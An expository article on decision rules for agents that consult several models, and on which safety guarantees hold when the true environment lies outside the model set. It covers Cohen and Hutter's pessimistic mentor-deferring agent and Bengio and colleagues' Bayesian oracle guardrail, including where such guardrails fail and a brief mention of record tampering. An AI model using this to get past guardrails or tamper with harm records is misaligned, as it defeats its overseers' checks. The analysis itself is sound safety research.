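# What agents that rely on a set of models can promise when the true environment is not in the set

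## Agents that consult a set of models, and the assumption they make

An agent that acts under uncertainty needs a model of what its actions will lead to. In the standard Bayesian treatment, that model is a single probability distribution. The agent gives every possibility a weight, averages over all of them, and takes the action with the highest average value. In a second approach, used in statistics, economics and more recently AI safety, the agent keeps several distributions and checks what each one implies before it acts. The appeal is caution, since an action that looks good under several quite different models seems safer than one that looks good only on average. Researchers have turned this intuition into theorems, which usually assume that the true model is among those the agent holds.

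A *model* here is a probability distribution over what happens, given what the agent does. The *model set* is the set of models the agent consults. For example, *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) describes a seventy-year-old smoker, John, who looks up his ten-year risk of a heart attack on the calculators of five medical bodies before deciding whether to buy insurance. Two of them give 25%, and the others give 27%, 50% and 53%. John now has a model set with four different members and no obvious way to weight them.

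Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, name three kinds of uncertainty that apply to John. Even with a single calculator he trusted, he would face risk, because an event with a 25% chance may or may not happen. With five, he also faces ambiguity, because he does not know how much weight each deserves. All five may also be wrong about men like him, which would be a case of *misspecification*, meaning that none of the models in the set is the true one. The *truth-in-set assumption* is the opposite premise, that one of them is true.

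A smaller case makes the arithmetic easy. A maintenance agent can install a software patch. If the patch works, the agent gains 2; if the patch brings the system down, the agent loses 100. Leaving the system alone gives 0. The agent has two models, one that puts the chance of the loss at 0.2% and one that puts it at 1%. Writing p for that chance, the expected value of installing the patch is

2(1 − p) − 100p = 2 − 102p,

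which comes to 1.796 under the 0.2% model and 0.98 under the 1% model.

### Three decision rules

The *status quo* is to leave the system alone, which the agent does by default unless its rule allows a change. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a doctor's established treatment, which a new treatment has to beat. As shorthand, a model "approves" an action when the action has a higher expected value than the status quo under that model.

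Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent leaves the status quo only for an action that is better under every model. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes this as requiring all the experts to agree. The patch is better under both models, so the agent installs it. Some versions of the rule require only that the action be at least as good as the status quo under every model, and the difference can matter when the two tie under some model. Suppose an action yields 1 in one state of the world and 0 in the other, while the status quo yields 0 in both. The action passes the weaker test under any set of models, but it fails the strict test if any model gives probability zero to the state where it yields 1.

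The unanimity rule often leaves two options unranked, because the first is better under one model and the second is better under another. The agent then keeps to the status quo. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) compares this with criminal law, where a court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise gives the default verdict of "not guilty".

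An agent that follows the *maxmin rule* finds each available action's lower expectation, which is the lowest expected value that any model in the set gives that action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectation is 0.98 for the patch and 0 for the status quo, so the agent again installs the patch. The rule ranks every pair of options, so the agent doesn't need a default.

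When the status quo has the same value under every model, as it does here, the two rules agree on whether to take a single proposed action. They can disagree when its value differs between models. Suppose the status quo is worth 5 under one model and 0 under another, and the action is worth 1 under both. Maxmin selects the action, because its lowest value is 1 and the status quo's is 0. Unanimity keeps the status quo, because it is worth more under the first model. The reverse cannot happen, because if an action is worth more than the status quo under every model, its lower expectation is also higher.

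A third model, added only for this example, puts the chance of the loss at 5% and so gives the patch an expected value of −3.1. The agent no longer installs the patch under unanimity, nor under maxmin, since the lower expectation has dropped from 0.98 to −3.1. In this *single-model veto*, one pessimistic model blocks the patch even though the patch has a positive expected value under the other two.

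The *supermajority rule* weakens the veto by approving an action when at least a fixed number or share of the models approve it. With a threshold of two out of three, the patch goes in. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have long built "two-out-of-three" voters into safety systems to balance false alarms against missed dangers. The threshold can vary with the stakes, up to unanimity for the most sensitive actions. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related scheme that combines the outputs of several generative models, some of which the designer takes to be safe. The scheme abstains when the models overlap too little; abstaining every time would also be safe, but it would produce no output.

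AI researchers have built agents on the maxmin rule. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps enough of its most probable models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implement a learning agent of the same family. It averages over the uncertainties for which it has sensible weights and takes the worst case over the rest. They argue that the worst-case step matters for safety because the agent then maximises a lower bound instead of an average-case prediction.

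### Where the rules come from

The statistician Abraham Wald made worst-case reasoning central to statistical decision theory in work that culminated in his 1950 book. His minimax criterion picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, which is maxmin with the sign reversed.

The other two landmarks came from economists in the 1980s who wanted to relax the standard theory of rational choice, in which a single probability distribution guides every decision. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley dropped the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options. He replaced it with an inertia assumption, under which the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

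Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness in their 1989 paper and weakened a different axiom, independence. Independence requires an agent that is indifferent between two bets to remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same third bet. But if a coin's bias is unknown, an agent may be indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails and still prefer half of each bet to either alone, because the mixture pays the same however the coin lands. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore required independence only when the third option is a sure thing, and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion. They proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms and a few routine conditions chooses as if by maxmin over some set of distributions. Gilboa and Maccheroni's later paper connected the two lines of work by showing that, with two further axioms, the same set can underlie both an agent's unanimous judgments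 and its maxmin choices. The agent can persuade others that its unanimous judgments are right, while others cannot persuade it that its maxmin choices are wrong.

None of these axioms mentions a true model. In Bewley's theory and in Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the set is subjective, and the theorist infers it from the agent's choices. The true model matters only when someone wants to treat the lower expectation as a fact about the world, and Wald's framework supplies the premise needed to do so. Marinacci states that the decision maker knows the true model belongs to the posited set, and adds in a footnote that this sets misspecification aside. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) likens the correct model to the phoenix of an old Italian libretto, which everyone says exists and nobody can locate, and calls the presumption "often questionable".

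They also place maxmin in a wider family of rules that let an agent consider distributions outside its set, subject to a penalty that depends on how far outside they lie. In plain maxmin this penalty is infinite, so the agent ignores those distributions. It therefore takes no precaution against all of its models being wrong, even though it is as cautious as possible about which of them is right.

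### Why the true model may be missing

Learning theorists call the assumption that the true environment is in the set *realizability*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state it for a Bayesian agent in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Under this assumption, the agent's prior gives nonzero probability to the environment that generates its observations. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth".

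A Bayesian agent keeps some guarantees even without the assumption that the true environment is in its set of models. One can think of its hypotheses as experts, with the agent shifting its trust towards those that have predicted well. If an expert starts with weight w, the agent's total prediction loss, measured in logarithms of probability, never exceeds that expert's by more than log(1/w). For a starting weight of one in a thousand, the excess stays below about 7, however long the agent runs and whether or not any expert is right. But the bound only compares the agent with its experts, so if the best expert predicts poorly, the agent may too. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's beliefs may also oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get causal structure wrong.

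Guarantees are harder to give for actions than for predictions. The main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, whose prior covers every computable environment. The relative bound on AIXI's predictions holds in any environment, but the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

An agent in the real world has reason to doubt that its set of models contains the true environment, because the agent is smaller than its surroundings. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent and leave no room for anything else. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea for agents that run as programs inside an unbounded environment able to carry out any computation. They prove that every such agent, however large, has a finite capacity, so some patterns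 of input and output lie beyond it. The result does not show whether the part of the world that the agent cannot represent affects the decision it faces, which we would need to know to judge a particular guarantee.

Other agents in the environment cause a different problem. AIXI is uncomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class the first one considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that any analysis that assumes the true environment is in the class no longer applies. Ordinary systems face a milder form of this problem. In an example from Aryal and colleagues, human drivers anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and adjust to it, so the environment depends on the agent's policy as well as its individual actions.

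In the worst case, the assumption is inconsistent, not just unrealistic. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different one, so no map can be right. They describe a technical remedy called reflective oracles, which avoid such paradoxes by randomising their answers where a contradiction would arise, but the agents that use them need unlimited computing power.

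The argument from size is weaker against sets of models than against single models, because an agent can hold a set that contains the true environment without writing that environment out. The constraint "the chance of the loss lies between 0.2% and 1%" admits infinitely many distributions, but a maxmin agent that adopts it needs to check only the two end points. Aryal and colleagues store only the corner points of their agent's sets for the same reason. This is much of why their framework, infra-Bayesianism, is attractive as an answer to the failure of realizability. But the agent secures only its value against the worst environment the set admits. If the constraint is false, the true environment is outside the set, however many environments the set admits.

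### When both models approve and both are wrong

Suppose the true chance that the patch brings the system down is 3%.

| | Chance of losing 100 | Expected value of installing the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2% | 1.796 |
| Second model | 1% | 0.98 |
| Truth | 3% | −1.06 |

All three rules lead the agent to install a patch that is worse than doing nothing. The rules differ in how they treat disagreement among the models, but under both models installing the patch is better than doing nothing. The agent's calculations are correct, since 0.98 is the worst case over its set. The error arises because the true chance is above the break-even chance of 2/102, or about 1.96%, while the chance in both models is below it.

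Both models could be false without the agent's choice doing any damage. If the true chance were 1.5%, for example, the patch would be worth 0.47, which is less than the agent's worst case but still better than the status quo. Some degrees of misspecification therefore make the agent's worst-case value wrong without harming its decision.

Anyone judging a guarantee for such an agent should therefore ask what is guaranteed, on what condition, and what happens if the condition fails. For the patch, the guarantee is an expected value of at least 0.98. The condition, as usually stated in such theorems, is that one of the two models is true. If neither is true, the proof gives no lower bound on the expected value, which could be 0.47, −1.06 or, if the patch is certain to fail, −100.

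## Stating the guarantee and finding its condition

The patch is guaranteed an expected value of at least 0.98 if one of the agent's two models is true, because the lowest value across the models cannot exceed the value under the true one. Most safety theorems for agents with model sets have a similar step in their proofs, which uses a minimum or maximum over the models to draw a conclusion about the true environment. Finding that step is the quickest way to find what the theorem assumes.

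The assumption that the true environment is in the set goes by several names. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study agents, such as self-driving cars, that must avoid forbidden states even while learning. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they call it "well-calibrated" if the true next state is always in that set. If every state in the set is safe, then the true next state is safe too. Their definition covers every state and action, but this argument uses it only for those the agent may try, so a theorem's stated condition can be stronger than the one its proof needs.

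The condition is easier to miss in theorems about Bayesian agents, because it may appear only as a prior weight in the denominator of an error bound.

### An agent that respects precedent

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter define an idealised agent of this type in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent has a countable class of world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward based on the history so far and the agent's latest action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a positive prior weight on every model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

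At each step the agent adds models to a shortlist in descending order of current weight until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, it shortlists the first three, whose weights sum to 0.98. It then applies the maxmin rule to whole policies, choosing the one whose lowest expected discounted reward across the shortlisted models is highest.

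A mentor, who may be a human, can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever the highest worst-case value it can achieve is zero.

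The truth-in-set assumption applies to the fixed class, but the agent consults only the shortlist, which changes as it learns. Cohen and Hutter therefore have to prove that the shortlist keeps what their argument depends on.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event is any condition on the history so far and the agent's next action, such as "the agent installs a patch that has at least a 2% chance of bringing the system down". Write E for the event, μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior weight. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

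1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. This holds over the agent's whole lifetime, though the mentor may still cause E. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. The designer only needs an upper limit on the computation it takes to recognise E, because the class must contain models that can detect it. That limit matters for the patch. In a post introducing the paper, Cohen notes that "taking an action that will probably cause some outcome later" counts as an event, but that it may be harder to recognise than the outcome itself and so fall outside the theorem.

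The proof relies on a model, μ_E, that is usually false. It matches the true environment until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

1. The class contains μ_E. Cohen and Hutter take the class to be all world-models that run within certain limits of time and memory. A program that runs μ and also checks for E stays within those limits, so if μ is in the class, μ_E is too. The constant c_E is the ratio of their prior weights, w(μ_E)/w(μ).
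2. Until E happens, both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at c_E.
3. The weight on the truth rarely falls far. When the data come from μ, the inverse of its weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. By Doob's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of k is at most 1/k. So the chance that the weight on μ ever shrinks by a factor of k is also at most 1/k.
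4. The models off the shortlist have a combined weight below 1 − β, so μ_E is on the shortlist as long as its weight exceeds that. Any policy that begins by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent defers to the mentor.

The argument can fail only if the weight of μ_E, which starts at c_E w(μ), ever falls to 1 − β. By step 3, the probability of this is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

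Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, so that μ_E starts with a weight of 0.00001. For 99% assurance, 1 − β can be at most 0.0000001, so the agent has to shortlist models until they cover 99.99999% of its belief. The bound is above zero only when β is above 0.99999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives 1 − 5,000, which provides no assurance.

Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, so that the data raise the weight on μ. If that weight rose to 0.5, 1 − β = 0.00005 would be enough. But those data cannot raise c_E, since nothing that happens before E distinguishes μ_E from μ. Cohen adds that more complex events require a higher β.

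If μ is not in the class, w(μ) is zero and the bound divides by zero. Step 1 no longer puts μ_E in the class, and step 3 has no positive weight to follow. However, the product c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E, and one could run step 3 on μ_E directly, because it agrees with μ about everything before E. The proof therefore only requires the class to contain a model that predicts the world exactly up to the event and zero reward afterwards. This condition is only slightly weaker than having the true environment in the class, since an agent that cannot represent the true environment can rarely represent such a near-copy.

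According to the paper's performance theorems, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would in the long run, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. The proofs also require the mentor's policy to be among the agent's models of the mentor, and the rewards that the agent actually receives to stay above some positive minimum. The safety proof requires neither condition. The performance theorems are purely asymptotic, so they don't establish how long the agent will take to catch up.

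One corollary of the safety theorem is that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that such actions are easy enough to recognise. This does not make the agent an imitator, because the corollary does not restrict how often it takes each of the actions that the mentor might take. For example, Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time.

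### An oracle that bounds the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics for a guardrail, a program that checks each action another system proposes. The guardrail blocks an action if its chance of causing harm may be above some limit. Nobody knows the true chance, so the paper derives an upper bound on it from a countable set of models, which it calls theories.

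They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its estimates, the other members can pull the result below the correct member's estimate, but the highest estimate can't be lower than that member's. For the patch, a committee with estimates of 0.2% and 1% would give an upper bound of 1%. If the true chance is 3%, no member has the correct theory and the bound is too low.

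Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail has to take their posterior weights into account. The easier case is independent data, where every observation comes from the same fixed distribution. If the true theory has positive prior weight, its posterior weight tends to 1, and from some point on it is the most probable theory. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Let that theory have weight q′ and harm probability h′, and let the true theory have weight q and harm probability h. Then

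q h′ ≥ q′ h′ ≥ q h.

The left inequality holds because the truth is the most probable theory, and the right one holds because the guardrail picked the theory with the largest product. Dividing by q gives h′ ≥ h, so the chosen theory does not understate the harm. If the truth has zero prior weight, q is zero, so the left inequality fails whenever q′h′ is positive, and we cannot divide by q. Even when the truth is in the set, the theorem does not give the point from which the bound holds.

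An agent's own actions usually influence what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a set of plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior weight and admit one if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α at 0.1, the top two get in. The third misses, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. Writing w(μ) again for the prior weight of the truth, they prove the following. If

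α < δ w(μ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any theory in the plausible set gives. This holds at every time and for every action.

The proof, like Cohen and Hutter's, tracks the inverse of the weight on the truth. Each new observation multiplies that inverse by

(probability under the weighted average of all the theories) / (probability under the true theory).

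The expected value of this ratio is its average over the possible observations, using the true theory's probabilities. These cancel the denominator, leaving a sum of probabilities under the weighted average, which is at most 1. The inverse weight therefore does not rise in expectation, so it is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, which is similar to Doob's, then shows that the weight on the truth never falls below δ w(μ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the plausible set contains every theory with a weight of at least α, it contains the truth, and the maximum over the set is at least the true probability of harm.

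If w(μ) is zero, the inverse weight is infinite from the start and no positive α satisfies the condition. This is not visible in the final inequality, which does not contain w(μ), but a weaker version of the bound includes w(μ) in its denominator.

For 99% assurance and a prior weight of 0.001, α has to be below 0.00001. The pessimistic agent needed a threshold a hundred times smaller, and that factor of a hundred is c_E. The oracle's theories assign a probability to harm, so only the true theory has to stay in the set. The pessimistic agent gets information about harm only through reward, so it depends on the altered copy μ_E, which has a lower weight.

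In practice, nobody can check the condition on α from the data, because w(μ) depends on which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues know w(μ) in their experiment only because they draw the true theory from 1,024 equally weighted possibilities. In other settings, the designer would have to argue for a lower bound on w(μ) as part of the safety case.

The bound also depends on how harm is recorded in the data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which a flag is set when harm occurs with one in which the flag is set when harm is recorded. The two make identical predictions while the recording works. If it fails, the data follow the second theory, and the first loses weight even though it describes what the designer cares about. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the plausible set until the first failure. A guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records,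 provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory. Like μ and μ_E, the two theories agree until something happens for the first time.

### Why the closest theory is not enough

Bengio and colleagues note that, for convergence with independent data, the closest theory in the set can stand in for the truth when the truth is missing. They measure closeness by relative entropy, the rate at which data from the truth count as evidence against a theory. The theories with the smallest relative entropy end up with all the posterior weight.

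Take the patch again, with a true failure rate of 3% and models at 0.2% and 1%. Each test installation shifts the log-odds towards the 1% model by an average of

0.03 ln(0.01/0.002) + 0.97 ln(0.99/0.998) ≈ 0.040.

After 200 installations the average shift is about 8.1, or odds of roughly 3,000 to 1. The agent becomes nearly certain of the 1% model, and further data make it more certain. It computes a harm bound of 1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 2% lets the patch through.

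If we replace the truth with the closest theory in the proof for independent data, h becomes that theory's harm probability, so h′ ≥ h means only that the guardrail is at least as cautious as that theory. To draw a conclusion about the world, we must also assume that the closest theory does not understate the harm. Being closest in relative entropy does not ensure this, because relative entropy measures the fit to all the observations together.

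For dependent data the repair fails earlier, at the cancellation. This step needs the observations to come from the same theory whose weight the proof is following. Bengio and colleagues give an example of a fair coin and two theories that err equally in opposite directions. Suppose the theories put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, with equal weight. On the next toss, the inverse weight of the 60% theory changes by an average factor of

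0.5 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.4) ≈ 1.04,

so it rises in expectation, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

With the same coin, convergence also holds only partly. Both theories are equally close to the truth, so their joint weight is 1, but the split between them never settles. A surplus of ten heads over tails, which is not unusual in 100 tosses, gives odds of about 58 to 1 for the 60% theory, and an equal surplus of tails reverses those odds. Bengio and colleagues show that the weight on each theory almost surely comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often.

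In general, a model's predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of decisions based on it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study agents that plan with a learned model and prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions. If a model puts the patch's chance of a loss at 1.95% when the true chance is 1.97%, it gives the patch an expected value of about 0.011 when the true value is about −0.009. They also show that a model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next, with a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, and still value every policy correctly. A model that always predicts the wrong name for the installer's log file could be an example.

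The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the promise instead. It analyses a system that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior and, under assumptions about the training process, bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It measures danger by the probability of harm under the posterior, and states that this is not the probability under the true distribution and that misspecification can make the posterior mistaken. If the posterior had settled on a 1% chance that the patch fails, the predictor could meet the guarantee while the patch failed 3% of the time. The conclusion no longer relies on the truth being in the set, but applying it to the world requires something like that assumption to get from the posterior to the facts. It is therefore worth checking which distribution the probability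 in a safety theorem refers to.

### Making the class large enough to contain the truth

Cohen and Hutter reply more directly that their agent could use all "semicomputable" stochastic world-models, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below to any accuracy. This class is countable, and they write that it is large enough to make the assumption "innocuous". If a program can simulate the environment, the class contains the true environment, and the designer does not have to guess the right physics in advance.

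This is a strong claim about what the class contains, but a world with a second such agent can still fall outside the class, as with AIXI.

The larger difficulty is that the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The prior weights have to sum to 1 over infinitely many models, so most models get very little. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit of program length, a common choice in this field. A true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much information as one long sentence of text, then has a prior weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. If c_E is still 0.01, 99% assurance requires a 1 − β of about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Data from the mentor can raise the weight, but the agent has to wait for them. Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident in its safety.

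The guarantee also requires more computation than is practical. The exact posterior involves an infinite sum, so Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm. It works through the models in order of prior weight until it has enough to determine the shortlist, then plans by going through every possible history up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8 combinations per step and about 10⁴¹⁴ histories. Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and accepts that approximations may ruin the safety results, although Cohen and Hutter write in the paper that they hope some will preserve them.

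So the reply works for an agent that nobody can run. Any agent that someone can run has to leave models out, and the true environment may be among them. The size of the ideal class is therefore little help in judging a real system. Bengio and colleagues treat this problem as unsolved for their oracle. They suggest bounds that need only partial explanations, which might remove the need for one theory to be right about everything.

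### A floor on value, or an improvement on the status quo

Even when the truth is in the set, a guarantee can disappoint someone who takes it for a different one. Consider an action and a status quo with these expected values:

| | Action | Status quo |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 0 |
| Second model | 2 | 3 |

Maxmin selects the action because its lowest value is 2, while the lowest value of doing nothing is 0. If the second model is true, the agent gets the guaranteed 2, but it would have gotten 3 by doing nothing. This loss of 1 relative to the status quo is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a minimum value.

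The unanimity rule guarantees an improvement. Writing V for expected value and a and s for the action and the status quo, the two promises are

- floor: true V(a) ≥ the lowest V(a) over the models;
- improvement: true V(a) − true V(s) ≥ the lowest V(a) − V(s) over the models.

Both guarantees require the true environment to be in the set, and neither implies the other. Unanimity rejects the action in the table because the lowest difference is −1. But it does not guarantee a safe minimum value. If a system is already failing, and a repair would cut the expected loss from 60 to 50 under every model, unanimity accepts the repair even though its value is −50.

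Organisations that already have a working procedure often want the second promise. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, develop it for sequences of decisions. They consider a manager who will replace the current policy, the baseline, only with one that is certain to do at least as well. They search for the policy whose worst-case improvement over the baseline, across the models in the set, is largest. That improvement is never negative, because they could always choose the baseline, which has an improvement of zero. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in reality if the true transition probabilities are in the set.

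A guarantee of improvement should be based on the difference between the two policies' values under each model, with the worst case taken over those differences. A common test instead accepts a new policy only if its lowest value over the models is at least the baseline's highest value. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy is worth 11 and the baseline 10 under one model, and −9 and −10 under another. The new policy is better by 1 whichever model is true, yet it fails the test because −9 is less than 10. Even the baseline would fail if compared with itself. The test in effect compares the new policy under its worst model with the baseline under its best, although both would operate in the same environment.

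Subtracting first also makes randomisation useful. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected improvement of 1/2 under either model.

Rejection under the unanimity rule is not evidence against an action. The rejected action in the table would have gained 2 if the first model were true. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about their own certificate, which uses the same worst-case difference. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing treatments when the data can only narrow a treatment's effect to an interval. If the interval contains zero, the best policy by this criterion keeps the baseline decision.

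Petrik and colleagues can partly justify the assumption that the set contains the true environment. They build the set around estimated transition probabilities, with a margin of error that shrinks as samples accumulate, so that the set contains the truth with a chosen probability. This relies on more basic assumptions, that the designer has listed the right states and drawn independent samples from the real system. It can also take a lot of data. For a system with two states and two actions, their formula requires about 115,000 samples of each action in each state to estimate the chance of a loss to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence.

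Finding the best policy by their criterion is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the designer knows exactly how the baseline behaves, though, the baseline's value is the same under every model, and the problem reduces to ordinary maxmin, which a computer can solve quickly. Petrik and colleagues base a practical shortcut on this. They set the margin of error to zero for the baseline's actions, reasoning that the data usually come from running the baseline and so describe it well. In their experiments, the resulting policies reliably improved on the baseline. But the shortcut also shrinks the set of models, and unless the estimates for the baseline are exactly right, the set no longer contains the true environment and the safety proof does not apply.

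## Working out how much survives when the truth is outside the set

When the true environment is missing from the set, the proof fails, but the promise can still hold. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, we can work out exactly how much of it survives. For each outcome, a model lists a probability, and we can treat an action as a list of payoffs, measured relative to the status quo so that doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of the action is the sum of each outcome's probability times its payoff.

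### The truth may be an average of the models

That sum is linear in the probabilities, so an action's value under a weighted average of two models is the same weighted average of its values under each. An action worth more than 0 under every model is therefore worth more than 0 under every weighted average of them. So the unanimity rule approves the same actions whether the agent uses the set or its *convex hull*, the set of all those weighted averages. The lower expectation doesn't change either, because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) states this for lower and upper expectations in general.

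For the patch, the hull of the two models contains every chance of a crash from 0.2% to 1%. If the true chance is 0.6%, both models are false, but the patch is worth 1.388, which is above the floor of 0.98. For both rules, it is enough that the truth lies in the hull, so it does not have to be in the set.

*Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* adds that closed convex sets (convex sets that include their boundary) correspond one to one with lower expectations. An agent's worst-case valuations therefore determine only the closed convex hull of its set. Bewley's theory, as *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) presents it, starts with a closed convex set. If the set contains finitely many models, its convex hull is already closed.

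Other decision rules can give different answers for a set and its hull. With models at 0.2%, 1% and 5%, a two-thirds vote approves the patch, but the models' equal-weight average puts the chance of a crash at about 2.07% and the value at −0.108. A supermajority rule can therefore approve an action that loses when the truth is in the hull. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) objects to using the hull under E-admissibility, which permits any action that is best under at least one model. Suppose one model predicts that a coin always lands heads and another that it always lands tails. The agent can bet on either side to win 1, or take a sure 0.6. The sure 0.6 isn't best under either model, but it is best under their fifty-fifty average, so E-admissibility permits it with the hull but not with the original set.

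### A bet that every model approves and that loses in fact

If the truth is outside the closed hull, no guarantee can cover all actions. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can always pass between a closed convex set and a point outside it. Here the points are lists of probabilities, and a flat surface consists of all the lists under which some fixed set of payoffs has expected value c. So there are payoffs whose expected value is above c under every model and below c under the truth. Subtracting c from each payoff lowers every expected value by exactly c, since probabilities sum to 1. This gives an action with a positive expected value under every model and a negative one under the truth.

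It follows that a promise of no loss on any conceivable approved action holds exactly when the truth is in the closed hull.

A version of the patch with three outcomes shows how such an action can arise. After installation, the machine may run without a fault, slow down, or crash. Someone offers the agent a contract to maintain the machine. The contract pays a fee of 1 whatever happens and another 100 if the agent has to repair a slowdown, but charges 1,000 for a crash.

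| | No fault | Slowdown | Crash | Expected value of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 101 | −999 | |
| First model | 97.8% | 2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Second model | 89% | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Truth | 95.4% | 4% | 0.6% | −1 |

In both models slowdowns are ten times as likely as crashes, so the same is true of every weighted average of the models. In reality slowdowns are less than seven times as likely. A designer who compared the probabilities outcome by outcome would miss this difference, because each true probability lies between the two models' figures. The contract earns money from slowdowns and loses it on crashes, so its value depends on the ratio of the two. The patch's value depends only on the chance of a crash and is still 1.388.

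Economists use the same argument to explain trade. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves that either the parties' beliefs are consistent with a common prior or there is a trade that they all accept. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) extends the notion of an acceptable bet to infinitely many states. Here the parties are the agent and someone who knows the truth, who would gladly offer the maintenance contract. An agent that accepts proposals from better-informed people or programs should therefore expect to be offered such bets more often than by chance.

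An agent that chooses from a few fixed actions is less exposed to errors in its models. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* that a worst-case decision depends on a distribution only through the expected losses of the available decisions. A designer can therefore ignore some large model errors, but only after checking which errors affect those losses.

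### One cautious-enough model

When someone has fixed the action in advance, the floor requires much less than a truth inside the hull. It is enough for one model in the set to be *cautious enough*, meaning that it rates the action no better than the truth does. If m is that model, then

true V(a) ≥ V(a) under m ≥ the lowest V(a) over the models.

With finitely many models, the condition is also necessary, because if every model overestimates the action's value, the lowest estimate is also too high. For a promise of improvement, the action's gain over the status quo under m must be no higher than the true gain.

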